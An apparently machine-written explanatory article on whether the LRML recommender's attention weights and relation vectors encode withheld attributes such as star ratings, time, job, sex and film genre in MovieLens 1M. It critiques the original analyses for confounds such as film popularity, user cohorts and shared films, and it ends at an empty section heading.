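# Testing whether a model of behaviour has encoded attributes it was never given

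## Hidden attributes, behaviour data and the model tested

A recommender system is software that narrows a large catalogue of films, songs or products down to the few that a particular person is likely to want. Most such systems learn from behaviour. For example, a film site keeps a log of who rated what, and a model trained on the log learns to predict further entries. Often the log is all the model receives, with no description of the films and only an arbitrary number for each person. Yet a person's job, age and sex have some bearing on what they watch, and so does a film's genre. Can the model's internal numbers come to reflect the job or the genre even though nobody supplied either?

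A hidden attribute is a property that researchers withhold from a model during training and use only afterwards, to test it. It may belong to a user, an item or a single event, such as the time of a rating. Tay, Luu and Hui (2018) ran a well-known test of this kind in *Latent Relational Metric Learning via Memory-based Attention for Collaborative Ranking*. They built a recommender called LRML, then looked inside it for attributes they had kept out of its training data.

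LRML learns from implicit feedback, data that records only that a user interacted with an item, with no score or label. Such data fits in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the user clicked, rated or bought the item, and 0 if not. A 0 is weak evidence of dislike, since the user has usually never come across the item.

### How behaviour can carry an attribute

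Suppose that four people have a choice of four films.

| | Thriller 1 | Thriller 2 | Romance 1 | Romance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, programmer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, programmer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara, nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev, nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model is given only the sixteen zeros and ones; the jobs and genres are shown for the reader. But the digits still reflect the jobs. The two programmers have two films in common, and so do the two nurses, while a programmer and a nurse have at most one. The columns reflect the genres in the same way, since two films of the same genre have two viewers in common and two films of different genres have at most one.

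Training turns these overlaps into distances. The model gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and adjusts these lists until users are nearer to the films they watched than to the films they did not. In the toy case, one number each is enough. Both thrillers are at −0.5, Romance 1 is at 0.3 and Romance 2 is at 0.8. Ana is at −0.6, Ben is at −0.1, and Cara and Dev are both at 0.6. Every user is then closer to each film they watched than to any film they skipped. This holds even for Ben, who watched films from both genres. He is 0.4 from each of his three films and 0.9 from the fourth. Each user's nearest neighbour among the users has the same job, and each film's nearest neighbour among the films has the same genre.

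The model tends to group people this way, but the data don't require it. Moving Ben to 0.1 still leaves him nearer to his own films than to Romance 2, but his nearest neighbours are now the nurses. The model also doesn't group people by every attribute. If Ana and Cara are left-handed and the other two are not, the original placement pairs each left-hander with a right-hander, because handedness had nothing to do with what these four watched.

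The mathematics behind this is best developed for words, where words that appear near each other in text correspond to films with viewers in common. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and assumes that each attribute acts separately on how often two words appear together. In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, two words that share attribute *k* co-occur 1 + *s* times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ on it 1 − *s* times as often, where *s* is the strength of that attribute. Words that share the attribute therefore co-occur three times as often as words that differ on it when *s* = 0.5, and about 1.2 times as often when *s* = 0.1.

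Korchinski and colleagues then take the logarithm of each co-occurrence rate relative to chance and find the few directions that account for the resulting table. The result is exact in this simple version. Apart from one constant direction, there is one direction per attribute, which records that attribute's value for every word. Stronger attributes get more weight, so an embedding with few dimensions will keep the strong attributes and lose the weak ones. A recommender might therefore reflect genre well and job poorly, or the reverse, depending on how much each one shifts behaviour.

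In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for continuous attributes. If the rate at which two months co-occur in text depends only on the interval between them, the embeddings of the twelve months fall on a closed loop. They found such loops in both simple word embeddings and large language models. The loop survived even when they deleted every sentence that mentions two months together. They attribute this to the time of year also affecting many other words, so that the months keep their places relative to those words. Something similar could hold for films. If a person's job slightly changes the odds for hundreds of titles, no single title has much effect on where the model places programmers.

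Neither result is about users and films, and real attributes do not act separately (most students are young, for example). The theory makes hidden attributes in a recommender unsurprising, but only a test can show how strongly a given model encodes them.

### Overlearning

Overlearning is the usual name for encoding more than the training objective calls for. The term comes from *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019). Song and Shmatikov trained a classifier to sort about 23,000 photographs of faces by gender, then trained a second classifier to guess race using only the numbers in the first one's last internal layer. The second classifier was right 62.18% of the time, against 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. When the gender classifier had trained on faces of only one race, the second classifier's accuracy was still between 60.8% and 62.0%.

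Song and Shmatikov used the term strictly, for attributes that are not statistically correlated with the training labels and are not finer or coarser versions of them. A user's job does not obviously qualify, because LRML's task is to predict which films people interact with, and job matters here because it may help with that. LRML fits only the looser sense that later writers use. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, apply the term to any information that a model encodes beyond its objective, and they list studies in which recommenders' user embeddings leaked private attributes.

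LRML also differs from the face classifier in its inputs, which makes its case more interesting. A photograph shows skin and features, so every input to the face classifier contains information about race. LRML's inputs are serial numbers, so anything it encodes about jobs must come from the pattern of who rated what.

### The data: MovieLens 1M

Tay and colleagues' attribute tests used data from MovieLens, a film recommender site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) covers about 4,000 films. According to the notes to its files, it contains 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users, all of whom joined in 2000 and rated at least 20 films. Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026), in *SplitLight*, a toolkit for auditing such datasets, counted 3,706 films with at least one rating, so the ratings fill about 4.5% of the user-by-film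 table.

| Field | Values in the files | Use in LRML |
|---|---|---|
| User number | 1 to 6,040 | Input |
| Film number | 1 to 3,952, with gaps | Input |
| Stars | 1 to 5, whole stars | Withheld |
| Timestamp | Seconds | Withheld from training; selects the test film |
| Sex | M or F | Withheld |
| Age | Seven bands, from under 18 to 56 and over | Withheld |
| Job | 21 codes, one of them "other" or not specified | Withheld |
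| Zip code | As the user gave it | Withheld |
| Title | Includes the year of release | Withheld |
| Genre | One or more of 18 | Withheld |

With the stars dropped, a one-star rating and a five-star rating both become a 1, so the model trains on films that people hated as if they were films that people chose. Tay and colleagues set aside each user's last film for testing, so the timestamps determined which user-film pairs the model never trained on, although no timestamp went into the model.

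The labels are also flawed, because users volunteered their demographic details and GroupLens did not check them. Someone who falsely ticked "lawyer" is still labelled a lawyer, and random errors like this will tend to hide a real link between job and behaviour.

Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, point out that MovieLens users rate films they saw elsewhere, working through lists that the site shows them. Until a redesign in 2014, the site ordered those lists strictly by its predictions of what the user would like. Some of the co-occurrence in the 2000–2003 data may therefore come from an older recommender, and if LRML groups films by genre, that recommender's predictions could be part of the reason.

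The site's routine also leads many users to enter all their ratings in a short time. Fan and colleagues found that 49% of users in the ratings from 2015 to 2018 finished within a single day. Ratings are even more concentrated in MovieLens 1M, where Volodkevich and colleagues found that the median user was active for about an hour, although a minority who came back raise the mean to 95 days. More than half of all ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, so the choice of "last" film is rather arbitrary for many users.

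### LRML step by step

LRML builds on a simpler recommender, Collaborative Metric Learning (CML), which works much like the toy example. CML places users near the films they interacted with and measures distance in the ordinary way. *Hierarchical Latent Relation Modeling for Collaborative Metric Learning* (Tran, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2021) explains that this groups similar items because distances obey the triangle inequality, so two items that are both close to one user cannot be far from each other. This causes a problem when someone enjoys both metal and classical music, because the two kinds of song belong far apart and the listener cannot be close to both.

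Tay and colleagues' remedy, LRML, computes a relation vector *r* for each pair of user and item, adds it to the user's position, and compares the result with the item. A small example with two numbers per embedding shows the steps.

1. **Embeddings.** The model looks up a list of numbers *p* for the user and *q* for the item. Say *p* = (0.6, 0.2) and *q* = (0.5, 0.8). In practice lists of 100 numbers worked best.

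2. **Elementwise product.** It multiplies the two lists entry by entry to get *s* = *p* ⊙ *q* = (0.30, 0.16). This is the joint description of the pair.

3. **Attention.** The model has *N* learned key vectors. It multiplies *s* by each key and sums, which gives one raw score per key. With keys (4, 0) and (0, 4) the scores are 1.20 and 0.64. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Here they are 0.64 and 0.36. These are the attention weights.

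4. **Relation vector.** To each key belongs a memory slice, another learned vector. The model mixes the slices in the proportions just found: *r* = *a*₁*m*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*m*ₙ. With slices (0, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.6), *r* comes to about (−0.07, 0.54).

5. **Score.** The score is the squared distance ‖*p* + *r* − *q*‖², and a lower score means a better fit. For this pair it is about 0.005. Without *r* it would have been 0.37.

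6. **Hinge loss.** Training sets each real pair against a corrupted pair that is absent from the log. The loss is max(0, score of the real pair + λ − score of the corrupted pair), where the margin λ is usually 0.2. Take a film at (0.6, 0.4) that the same user never rated. Its score is 0.118, so the loss is 0.005 + 0.2 − 0.118, or about 0.086. Because the loss is above zero, training shifts the vectors to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches the margin, the loss is zero and this comparison has no further effect.

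In the last step, LRML reuses the real pair's *r* for the corrupted pair. Tay and colleagues tried computing a separate *r*, but this performed much worse. They also kept every user and item embedding within distance 1 of the origin to prevent overfitting.

The memory is a small part of the model. Twenty slices worked well on most datasets. With 100 numbers per vector, the keys and slices together contain 4,000 learned numbers, compared with about 975,000 in the embeddings for 6,040 users and 3,706 films. All users and films share the slices, so an attention weight means the same thing for every pair. This makes the slices a convenient place to look for general patterns. At the start of training, the attention weights are almost equal for every pair because all the learned numbers begin close to zero.

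LRML's extra components improved accuracy only slightly over CML on MovieLens 1M. Tay and colleagues ranked each user's test film against 100 films the user had not rated. LRML put the test film in the top ten for 73.97% of users, and CML did so for 72.16%.

### What can reach the vectors

The model looks up *p* and *q* by serial number and computes every quantity in steps 2 to 5 from them. After training, a given user and film therefore always produce the same attention weights and the same *r*. The stars and the hour of a rating are not inputs, so any information the relation vectors carry about an event must come from which user and which film were involved, including how the two combine.

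A model could pick up information about stars by several routes, because some users are generous, some films are generally admired, and some films suit particular users. For time, the most obvious route is the user. If someone did all their rating in one hour in November 2000, their serial number is enough to date their ratings. A model that grouped users by the films they encountered that month would seem to track time without representing when any particular rating was made.

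However, a vector that only identifies a user does not show that the model has encoded the user's job. Anyone with the user file could look up the job from a serial number or from a unique list of random numbers assigned to that user. Finding that users with the same job have similar vectors would be more informative, because that similarity has to come from the log.

### Three different claims

"The model encodes the user's job" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

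Saying that a model has encoded people's jobs can mean that jobs and vectors are correlated, meaning that programmers' vectors differ on average from nurses' vectors by more than chance would explain. This is the weakest reading. With a million ratings, a difference can be clearly detectable but too small to help guess any one person's job.

"Encoded" can mean that someone can read a user's job from the user's vector. This requires a rule that takes a new user's vector and predicts the job correctly more often than blind guessing would. Song and Shmatikov's second classifier was such a rule. This is the meaning that matters for privacy, because an outsider who obtains the embeddings can do damage with such a rule whether or not the recommender uses job.

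It can also mean that the model uses the job, so that altering the part of the vector that carries it would change the model's recommendations. Being able to read the job accurately from the vector does not establish this. Song and Shmatikov retrained their face classifier with a penalty for revealing race, and the accuracy of guessing race fell from 62.18% to 53.28%, which removed nearly half of the advantage over always guessing the most common race. The classifier's accuracy at its own task, identifying gender, only fell from 90.38% to 90.15%, so the task evidently required little of the lost information. But the retrained classifier may have reached its answers in a different way, and the original may have relied on race more than the comparison suggests. Testing this would require altering the race information in the original classifier and checking whether its answers change.

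Tay and colleagues ran two analyses on LRML. The first averaged attention weights by rating and by date, which gives evidence about correlation. The second compared nearest neighbours, which gives evidence about correlation and a little about reading, since copying the nearest neighbour's job is a crude way to guess a person's job. Neither analysis alters anything inside the model, so neither can show that the model uses the attributes.

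## Averaging attention weights by rating and by time

Tay and colleagues asked whether LRML's attention weights differ between one-star and five-star ratings, and between early and late ones.

1. Sort the user-film pairs by the hidden attribute. For stars, this gives five groups.
2. Put each pair through the trained model and record its attention weights.
3. Within each group, average the weights separately for each slice.
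4. Plot the averages as a heat map, a grid in which colour represents size. Each group has a column and each slice has a row.

The cell for slice *i* and group *v* holds the average attention weight, (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ(*u*, *f*), over the *n* pairs of user *u* and film *f* in that group. If a slice's weights for three one-star pairs are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15, its one-star cell is 0.11. When a row changes colour steadily from the one-star column to the five-star column, that slice's average weight rises or falls with the rating.

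### Where to cut time

Ratings in MovieLens 1M take only five values, but timestamps are recorded to the second. According to RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details*, the first rating dates from 25 April 2000 and the last from 28 February 2003. That period contains about 90 million seconds and only one million ratings, so a heat map with a column for each second would be mostly empty. Researchers therefore have to group the timestamps into bins and average the attention weights within each bin.

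Equal-width bins each cover the same length of time, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of ratings. The choice matters here because the ratings arrived unevenly. By RecSysWiki's monthly counts, 90.5% of them date from 2000, and 29% from November 2000 alone.

| | Ten equal-width bins | Ten equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a bin | About 104 days | From under a month to 26 months |
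| Ratings in a bin | 93% of all ratings are in the first three | About 100,000 |
| November 2000 | Parts of two bins | Nearly three bins |
| January 2001 to February 2003 | More than seven bins | Just under one bin |

Suppose that a slice has a weight of 0.10 for every rating made in 2000 and 0.14 for every later rating. With equal-width bins, its row is dark for three columns and bright for seven, which looks like a large and lasting change. With equal-count bins, the same row is dark for nine columns and bright only in the last. With only two equal-count bins, the averages are 0.100 and 0.108, and a reader could easily miss the change.

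Tay and colleagues used ten bins in ascending order but did not say how they set the bin edges. A trend across their columns could therefore be a trend within the year 2000, or it could mostly reflect the small minority of ratings that came later.

### Two heat maps

In the heat map for stars, Tay and colleagues found that slices M2 to M4 were mostly associated with ratings of one or two stars, and high weights on M6, M7 and M9 with ratings of four or five. They concluded that LRML had encoded the ratings and that it seemed possible to infer them from the attention weights alone. They attributed this to the model learning to identify sentiment while learning relations between users and films.

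In the heat map for time, the average weight on M8 rose from the earliest bin to the latest, and the weight on M6 fell. Tay and colleagues took this as fairly safe evidence that the memory also encodes time.

Both conclusions rest on judging the colours by eye. Tay and colleagues gave no error bars or numerical test, and they did not report whether the patterns reappear after retraining. The averages also don't show how much individual weights vary, which matters for the claim about inferring stars.

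Suppose a slice averages 0.10 over the one-star pairs and 0.11 over the five-star pairs, and individual weights are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 0.05. MovieLens 1M has 56,174 one-star ratings and 226,310 five-star ratings. With groups that large, the gap of 0.01 is about 42 times its standard error, which would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. But given equal numbers of one-star and five-star pairs, someone using the weight to tell them apart would be right only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

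Even the figure of 42 is too generous, because it treats every pair as an independent observation. The average user supplies 166 ratings and the average film receives 270, and pairs that share a user or a film will tend to have similar weights. Resampling whole users and whole films at random, and recomputing the averages each time, would give sensible error bars.

### Good films get more stars

A slice's average attention weight can rise with the star rating even when the model has no information about how anyone felt about a film. Suppose two films have 100 ratings each, and film A is widely admired while film B is not. A slice gives a weight of 0.30 to every pair that includes film A and 0.10 to every pair that includes film B, whoever the user is.

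| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of film A | 4 | 8 | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| Ratings of film B | 36 | 32 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Average weight of the slice | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The average weight more than doubles from the one-star column to the five-star column, entirely because film A makes up a tenth of the first and nine tenths of the second. Someone who hated film A has exactly the same weight on this slice as someone who loved it.

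The model could produce this result without encoding quality if it treated films A and B differently for some reason that correlates with quality. Popularity is an obvious candidate, since the log records how many people rated each film, and popular films may be better liked on average. In that case, a slice that correlates with popularity would also appear to correlate with star ratings.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by subtracting each film's average weight from the weight of each of its pairs, then averaging the remainders by star rating. This leaves only the variation within each film. For the two films above, every remainder is zero, so the row becomes flat. If a real slope remained on MovieLens 1M, it would mean that people who liked a film have different weights from people who disliked the same film.

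Users who rate generously could still account for that slope, because a slice that gets more attention for them will also get more attention at high ratings. So the researcher should correct for each user's average rating as well, preferably in one regression that estimates the user and film effects together. Any remaining slope would reflect how well a particular film suited a particular person, which is the closest thing to sentiment that LRML could represent.

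LRML's design allows for such a match. From the softmax formula, the logarithm of the ratio between the weights of slices *i* and *j* is

log(*a*ᵢ / *a*ⱼ) = Σ *p*_d *q*_d (*k*ᵢ_d − *k*ⱼ_d),

where *d* runs over the positions in the embeddings, *p* and *q* are the user's and the film's embeddings, and *k* is a slice's key. Every term multiplies a number from the user by a number from the film, so the same film can push one person's attention towards a slice and another person's away from it. But if most users have similar values in the positions that count, the sum depends almost entirely on the film, as in the example. The heat map cannot distinguish these two situations, and Tay and colleagues did not report the comparison within films that could.

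### Late ratings come from different people

The claim about time has a similar problem, because comparing two time bins largely means comparing two different sets of users. Volodkevich and colleagues report a median of about an hour between a user's first and last rating in MovieLens 1M, so at least half of the users will normally have all their ratings in a single bin.

Suppose everyone who joined in August 2000 has a weight of 0.10 on M8 for every film, and everyone who joined in November has a weight of 0.15. The average weight on M8 rises between the two months even though nobody's weights have changed. August and November were the two busiest months and together accounted for 47% of all ratings. If the newcomers in those months had somewhat different tastes, perhaps because they had heard of the site in different places, the heat map would show a trend over time that mostly reflected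 when users joined.

Many users in later MovieLens data also did all their rating within a few days. About half of Fan and colleagues' users from 2015 to 2018 had finished after one day, and more than 85% had finished after five. In ratings from 2009 to 2019, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, found that users were typically active for less than a year, many of them for a single day. These figures can't be assumed to hold for MovieLens 1M.

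GroupLens limited MovieLens 1M to people who joined in 2000, so practically every rating from 2001 onwards comes from someone who came back or kept using the site. Volodkevich and colleagues found that the latest 10% of ratings cover more than 76% of the dataset's time span. If the time heat map used equal-width bins, most of its columns would therefore describe this small group of loyal users.

People who come back may also rate different films, because they have already rated the famous ones. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the later data. Among users with at least 90 ratings whose last rating was in 2016, their first 15 ratings covered 2,799 different films and their 76th to 90th covered 4,811. By then the site started newcomers on a small pool of well-known films. It may not have done so in 2000, so this is only weak evidence about the older data.

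Tay and colleagues found that the average attention weight on M6 is higher for high ratings and falls over time. The two heat maps could reflect the same pattern if M6 goes with famous, admired films and late ratings tend to involve more obscure or less admired ones. Comparing the average star rating in each time bin would be a quick way to look into this.

As with stars, a fuller check would take the users who returned to rate more films, subtract each user's average weight, and see whether the remainders still rise or fall over time. LRML always gives the same weights for a given user and film, so any drift within one user must come from a change in the films that person rated. Subtracting the film averages too would show how much of the drift comes from everyone moving to the same kinds of film.

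The film someone rated can also indicate when they rated it. Ji and colleagues plotted how the popularity of individual films changes from year to year, and noted that a film can only collect ratings once it is on the site. The film gives a good deal of information about the date when ratings span ten years, but there is less scope for this in MovieLens 1M, where nine tenths of the ratings fall within about eight months.

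### Weights that must sum to 1

M8's rise and M6's fall might be a single change. The attention weights for a pair sum to 1, so the averages in each column of the heat map also sum to 1. If one slice gains 0.05 from one column to another, the other slices must lose a total of 0.05.

If three slices each have a raw score of 1, softmax gives each a weight of 0.333. Raising only the third score to 2 increases its weight to 0.576 and lowers the other two weights to 0.212 each. Someone who saw only the weights might report that the first slice had become less important, even though its raw score hadn't changed.

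For a single pair, a rise in one score shrinks all the other weights by the same proportion, here by 36%, so the largest of them loses the most in absolute terms. A slice that falls from 0.30 to 0.27 is easier to see on a heat map than one that falls from 0.03 to 0.027, though both fall by a tenth. If M6 had a large weight to begin with, it could be the only slice that visibly fell as M8 rose.

Ratios between slices avoid this problem. In the example, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 1 both before and after the change. To find out whether M6 fell on its own, one could average the logarithm of its ratio to another slice, such as M7, in each time bin. If that average stays level over time, M6 and M7 shrank in proportion.

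### Picking rows after looking

Tay and colleagues looked at all the slices and reported the ones that seemed to follow the star ratings. With enough rows, some will do so by chance. If the five averages in a row were in random order, the two highest would be in the one-star and two-star columns a tenth of the time, and in the four-star and five-star columns another tenth. So a fifth of rows would seem to go with either bad or good ratings.

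Tay and colleagues named six such slices. In a model with twenty slices, the usual number, this rule would pick out four on average, and six or more about 20% of the time. In a model with ten, it would pick out six or more only about 0.6% of the time. These figures treat the slices' weights as independent, which is not quite right because the weights sum to 1, and readers judging by eye don't follow such a simple rule. But the figures show that whether six slices is a striking number depends on how many the model has.

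If M8 really did rise at every step, chance is a poor explanation for the trend over time, because ten shuffled columns come out in strictly rising order only once in 3,628,800 tries. A gradual change in who was using the site is still a good explanation, since it would make neighbouring bins similar and distant bins different.

One remedy is to choose the slices using half of the films and test them on the other half. If the same films appeared in both halves, a pattern due to a few famous films would seem to replicate. For the trend over time, the data should be split by user instead. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, would show what chance can produce.

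### Training the model again

Different random starting numbers could give LRML different attention weights with similar accuracy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, saw this in another kind of recommender. Their model links users to items through chains of related products, brands and categories, and weights these chains by attention. Three training runs gave visibly different weights to the same 16 chains. Over ten runs, only 16% of the chains they sampled had weights that stayed about the same.

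Li and colleagues also added an irrelevant chain to the real ones, and the attention weights did not distinguish it from them. They also found that attention tended to give more weight to common, general chains, such as those that pass through the category "Musical Instrument" in a dataset of musical instruments. If attention in LRML has a similar tendency, film popularity would be a more plausible source of the trend with stars. However, LRML's attention covers a fixed set of learned slices, and it may be either more stable or less stable.

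Repeating the LRML experiment would take some care because the slices are numbered arbitrarily in each run. The relation vector is a sum over slices, so reordering the slices along with their keys leaves the model's output unchanged. M6 in one run might correspond to M2 in another, or to no single slice. A researcher would have to compare whole patterns instead, for example by measuring in each run how strongly the weights as a set vary with star rating within each film. The same measurement on an untrained copy of the model would be a useful baseline.

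### Attention as an explanation

Even if all these checks supported Tay and colleagues, it would still be unclear how much the attention weights affect the recommendations. Researchers call importance scores faithful if they reflect what the model relies on, and they have long disagreed about whether attention weights are faithful.

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) tested this on recommenders that make predictions from a user's past actions, taken in order. In these models, attention weights show how much each past action contributes at a given stage of the calculation. The researchers trained two copies of each model, one to supply the importance scores and the other with about 5% of past actions blanked out at random so that it was used to gaps.

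They then sorted each user's past actions by importance, divided them into groups of about 5% each, and blanked out one group at a time in the second copy. If the scores are faithful, blanking out an important group should cause a large drop in the probability of the predicted outcome. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between a group's average importance and the probability after that group was blanked out. A correlation of −1 is ideal, one near 0 is no better than random scores, and a positive one means the actions with higher scores tended to matter less.

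The tests used MovieLens 1M and 100 users from KuaiRand-1k, a dataset of short-video viewing. The models tested included a plain Transformer, the type of network also used in language models, and two well-known recommenders based on it, SASRec and BERT4Rec.

| Model | Attention, KuaiRand-1k | Attention, MovieLens 1M | Attention with gradients, MovieLens 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | +0.930 | −0.951 | −0.986 |
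| SASRec | +0.375 | −0.032 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | −0.746 | −0.944 | −0.961 |

Raw attention was close to ideal for the plain Transformer on MovieLens 1M but almost exactly wrong for the same type of model on KuaiRand-1k. On MovieLens 1M, it worked well for two models and was useless for SASRec. The last column shows a method that also accounts for how sensitive the output is to each attention weight. This method was far more reliable on MovieLens 1M, though with the plain Transformer it weakened to −0.308 on KuaiRand-1k histories of 1,000 actions. Attention can therefore be a faithful guide, but researchers have to check it for each model and dataset.

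The benchmark does not bear directly on LRML's heat maps, because Pandey and colleagues tested attention over inputs, while LRML attends over memory slices. An experimenter can blank out a past action, which is a real event, but a slice is a vector the model learned, and the effect of giving it more weight depends on what the vector contains. Moving an amount δ of weight from slice *i* to slice *j* changes the relation vector by δ(*m*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ). If M6 and M8 contained nearly the same numbers, the shift from M6 to M8 over time would be clearly visible on the heat map but would have almost no effect on any recommendation.

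A shift in attention weights can have little effect on the score even when the slices differ. In the earlier example of LRML's steps, the two slices were (0, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.6), with weights of 0.64 and 0.36. Moving 0.1 of weight from the first to the second would show clearly on a heat map, but it would change the pair's score only from 0.0048 to 0.0029, a difference of about a hundredth of the usual training margin of 0.2. Similarities between relation vectors are a better guide than attention weights to what enters the score, because the relation vector combines the weights with the contents of the slices.

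## Comparing the attributes of nearest neighbours

In their second analysis, Tay and colleagues compared relation vectors instead of attention weights. They reasoned that similar user-film pairs should have similar relation vectors, so they looked for pairs with close vectors and checked whether the users and films had the same attributes.

1. Take the test pairs, one for each of the 6,040 users.
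2. Compute the relation vector *r* for each pair.
3. Compare every relation vector with every other by cosine similarity, which is *r*·*r*′ / (‖*r*‖ ‖*r*′‖). It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. For 6,040 pairs, this takes about 18.2 million comparisons.
4. Find each pair's nearest neighbour, the pair with the highest cosine similarity to it.
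5. Look up the withheld labels and count how often a pair and its neighbour share an age band, a job, a sex or a film category.

Here are five made-up pairs with two numbers per relation vector.

| Pair | User | Film | Relation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 25–34, programmer | A, thriller | (0.1, 0.5) |
| 2 | Man, 25–34, lawyer | B, comedy | (0.2, 0.5) |
| 3 | Woman, 25–34, lawyer | B, comedy | (0.1, 0.2) |
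| 4 | Woman, 35–44, writer | C, drama | (0.5, 0.1) |
| 5 | Man, 18–24, programmer | D, drama | (0.6, 0.3) |

Pair 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.983 with pair 2, 0.965 with pair 3, 0.614 with pair 5 and 0.385 with pair 4, so its nearest neighbour is pair 2. The same calculation gives these matches for the other pairs.

| Pair | Nearest neighbour | Cosine | Age | Job | Sex | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
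| 1 | 2 | 0.983 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0.997 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.997 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 0.965 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.965 | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Match rate** | | | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

Two of the five pairs match on both category and job, so the joint match rate is 40%. Nearest neighbours aren't always mutual. For example, pair 2 is the nearest to pair 1, but pair 3 is the nearest to pair 2.

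Tay and colleagues used only the test pairs, in which each user appears once, so a pair's nearest neighbour always belongs to someone else. If they had used all million ratings, many ratings would probably have had a neighbour from the same user, which would automatically match on age, job and sex.

### LRML's match rates

| Attribute | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Age | 25.81% |
| Job | 20.06% |
| Sex | 65.73% |
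| Film category | 51.19% |
| Category and job together | 15.07% |

All five rates were higher than the chance rates Tay and colleagues calculated. In their discussion they write only that this "might signal" that similar pairs have similar relation vectors, but elsewhere they state outright that the relation vectors encode the attributes.

They also inspected the matches by hand and reported that many involved a programmer with a thriller, or a technician or engineer with a thriller. They found this intuitive because the two professions are related. However, they gave no counts, and a combination can turn up often because there are many programmers and many thrillers. Match rates also ignore how close two different values are. A programmer whose neighbour is an engineer counts as a mismatch, just like a programmer whose neighbour is a farmer, and someone aged 34 doesn't match someone aged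 35 if they fall into different age bands.

Tay and colleagues did not discuss what the joint rate shows about the overlap between job and category matches. If all the rates describe the same set of pairs, 29% of the neighbours that match on category also match on job (15.07 out of 51.19), compared with only 10% of those that don't match on category (4.99 out of 48.81). This could happen if some neighbours are very close, perhaps because both pairs contain the same film, while the rest are nearly random.

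### Which pairs, and which genres?

Tay and colleagues wrote that they selected the pairs with the highest cosine similarity. This could mean that they found the nearest neighbour of every test pair, as in the example, or that they kept only the most similar pairs in the whole test set. The two methods can give very different match rates. Keeping only pairs 2 and 3, the closest two of the five made-up pairs, would give match rates of 100% for age, job and category, and 0% for sex.

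No number of job matches out of 6,040 pairs rounds to the published 20.06%, since 1,211 matches would be 20.05% and 1,212 would be 20.07%. Tay and colleagues may have counted fewer pairs, averaged several runs, or cut off 20.066% instead of rounding it. The other four rates are all possible with 6,040 pairs, so I would not rule out the first reading because of this mismatch.

The rule for matching genres is also unclear. Many films in MovieLens have several genres. A film listed as action and thriller matches one listed as crime and thriller if sharing one genre is enough, but not if all the genres have to agree or if only the first one listed counts. Tay and colleagues mention an "exact match" of category and job, but this may only mean that both attributes matched. If one shared genre is enough, films with four or five genres match a large part of the catalogue, and the match rate will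 rise whenever such films are neighbours. The chance rate has to be calculated with the same rule, or the comparison means little.

### Two pairs with the same film

Pairs 2 and 3 in the example both contain film B, so they were bound to match on category regardless of what the model had learned about comedies.

This must also be possible in LRML's test set. Its 6,040 pairs draw on only 3,706 films, so at least 2,334 pairs repeat a film from another pair. Pairs that share a film are also likely to be close, because their relation vectors can differ only through the user's embedding.

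A small proportion of shared films could explain the category result. If 13% of the nearest neighbours contained the same film, and the rest matched only at the 43.87% rate that Tay and colleagues calculated for chance, the overall match rate would be 0.13 × 100% + 0.87 × 43.87%, or about 51.2%, the rate they observed. They did not report how many neighbours shared a film.

Research on music shows how large the effect can be. Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer (2005), in *Improvements of Audio-Based Music Similarity and Genre Classificaton*, guessed each track's genre from the track that sounded most similar. In their collections, all tracks by one artist had the same genre, so a method that only recognised the artist would get the genre right. When they excluded neighbours by the same artist, accuracy fell from 79% to 64% on one collection and from 71% to 27% on another. The first collection had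 about six tracks per artist and the second had about 24, which probably explains much of the difference between the two drops.

The same fix would work for LRML, by skipping any neighbour with the same film and taking the next nearest. In the example, pair 1 then becomes the nearest neighbour of both pair 2 and pair 3. The match rate falls from 80% to 40% for category and from 40% to zero for job.

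Job matches can depend on shared films because a film's audience is not a random sample of users. If 90% of a film's viewers are women, two of its viewers have the same sex 82% of the time. A relation vector that identified only the film would still produce matches on sex. Excluding identical films only partly solves this, since different films can have similar audiences. A stricter check would replace each neighbour's user with a random viewer of the neighbour's film. If the job match rate stayed at 20%, the relation vectors would have added no information about jobs beyond what the film's audience gives.

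Another option is to keep the same-film neighbours but count them separately. *Artist Considerations in Offline Evaluation of Music Recommender Systems* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) did this for song recommendations, separating artists the user had already listened to from new ones. One recommender made 12,751 correct suggestions from known artists and 1,682 from new ones, while an older one made 8,370 and 1,593. Almost all of the newer recommender's advantage came from known artists. Separate match rates for same-film and different-film neighbours would show where LRML's category matches come from.

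### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

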